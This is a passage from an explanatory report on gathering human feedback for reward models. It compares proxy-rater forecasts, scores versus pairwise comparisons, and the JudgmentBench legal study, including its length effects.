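| Translations, one person | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one person | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
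| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The gain levelled off most for the experts' consistency and fluency scores. Those scores averaged about 4.7 out of 5, so even the best summaries could score only slightly above the average.

The number of reference raters mainly affected the estimate of $B$. On the summaries, adding a second expert to the reference reduced the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043. Including $B$ stopped helping when the artificial noise added to the ratings reached one standard deviation for experts and half a standard deviation for crowd workers. A developer with very few or very noisy reference ratings may therefore do as well with $A$ alone. Independent noise in the reference makes $A$ less precise but doesn't bias it.

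Choi and colleagues also conclude that reliability doesn't determine the gain, because a forecast based on reliability alone had an error of 0.088 on the summaries and 0.623 on the translations. But that forecast treated all the variation in the reference averages as real differences in quality, when part of it was rater noise. If the raters are interchangeable, $A$ should equal $\sqrt{2}$ times single-rater reliability times the standard deviation of the scores. For the crowd workers' coherence scores, that is 1.414 × 0.494 × 0.926, or 0.647, which matches the average $A$ they report. The other three criteria match as closely. Reliability therefore predicts most of the gain when the proxy is one of a group of similar raters, but it can't do so for GPT-4o, whose scores may depend on different qualities.

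Checking scores against a group of similar raters can't reveal errors that the whole group shares. On coherence, single-rater reliability was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.57 among the experts, but only 0.23 when all eight were analysed together. Raters agreed far more within their own group than with the other group. A model optimised for one crowd worker's scores would seem improved to the other crowd workers, but the experts might see much less improvement.

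The forecasts also apply only to small amounts of optimisation. Choi and colleagues tested them mainly up to $d=0.10$, and even choosing the better of two responses usually gives a $d$ of about 0.19. When they trained a small language model on preferences from one reward model and measured the result with another, the average gain was 0.021 and the average forecast error was 0.017, so the forecast was only slightly better than predicting no gain.

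### Scores or comparisons

Whether raters score responses or compare them affects both the training data and the evaluation of the trained model. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues had the same responses rated from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared in pairs. In 58% of 500 human comparisons, the rater's choice did not match the choice implied by the ratings. For comparisons made by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 59.4%.

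These figures count a tie as a separate outcome, so they do not show that people usually reversed their preference. Two ratings of 6 followed by a choice of either response, for example, counted as a mismatch. About 80% of the responses were rated above 4, so most fell into only three categories, which must have produced many ties. People also disagreed with each other when they used the same format. One person's choice agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

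Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons beat the original model's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained system led by 4 points and the ratings-trained one by 5. The evaluation format therefore affected which training method looked better, although the one-point difference under ratings could be chance.

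A newer study, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), favours comparisons more clearly. A language model wrote responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, following instructions that asked for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision, judgement and similar qualities. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level using an expert-written rubric or compared the three possible pairs of those responses. The rubrics awarded points for required elements and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. In all, 51 lawyers provided 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

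| | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Single judgements that favour the intended better response | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points (6.7 to 18.6) |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes | |

The two measures differ so much for comparisons because the rank correlation combines about 17 lawyers' choices for each pair of quality levels in a task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, a majority of three independent lawyers is right 74% of the time and a majority of 17 about 93%. A developer's results with one to three raters per pair should therefore be closer to the 66.9% than to the 0.908.

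Much of the comparisons' success may come from length, since the responses intended to be better were also longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker responses to be the longer ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce their 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the rubric scores may also have benefited from length. Longer legal work can be better because it covers more exceptions, so the length effect may not all be bias.

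The rubrics also differ from an ordinary rating scale. About three quarters of the comparisons on single rubric criteria were ties, which suggests that many criteria didn't measure what the instructions had varied. JudgmentBench is therefore evidence against these rubrics, but provides little evidence about ratings from 1 to 7. Dsouza and Kovatchev did compare a 5-point scale with direct choices, and found slightly less agreement on the choices.

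### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons can't show how good a response is in absolute terms. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference, so the logistic loss can't determine the minimum reward for an acceptable answer. If two answers about the government scheme both omit the application deadline, raters may unanimously prefer the clearer one. The label would be the same if both answers were complete and one was slightly better written. A developer who wants to withhold answers below a certain standard needs scores, or at least a separate judgement of whether each answer is acceptable.

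A preference alone also doesn't show why one response did better. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics can show this and let others audit each criterion. Comparing every pair can also take more judgements. Five responses require ten comparisons but only five ratings, although each comparison may be quicker.

A developer can get some of the benefits of both scores and comparisons by having the same person score two responses side by side and say which is better. Her severity cancels out in the preference because it applies to both responses. The scores show how good she thinks each response is, and her preference distinguishes the two even when she gives both a 5.
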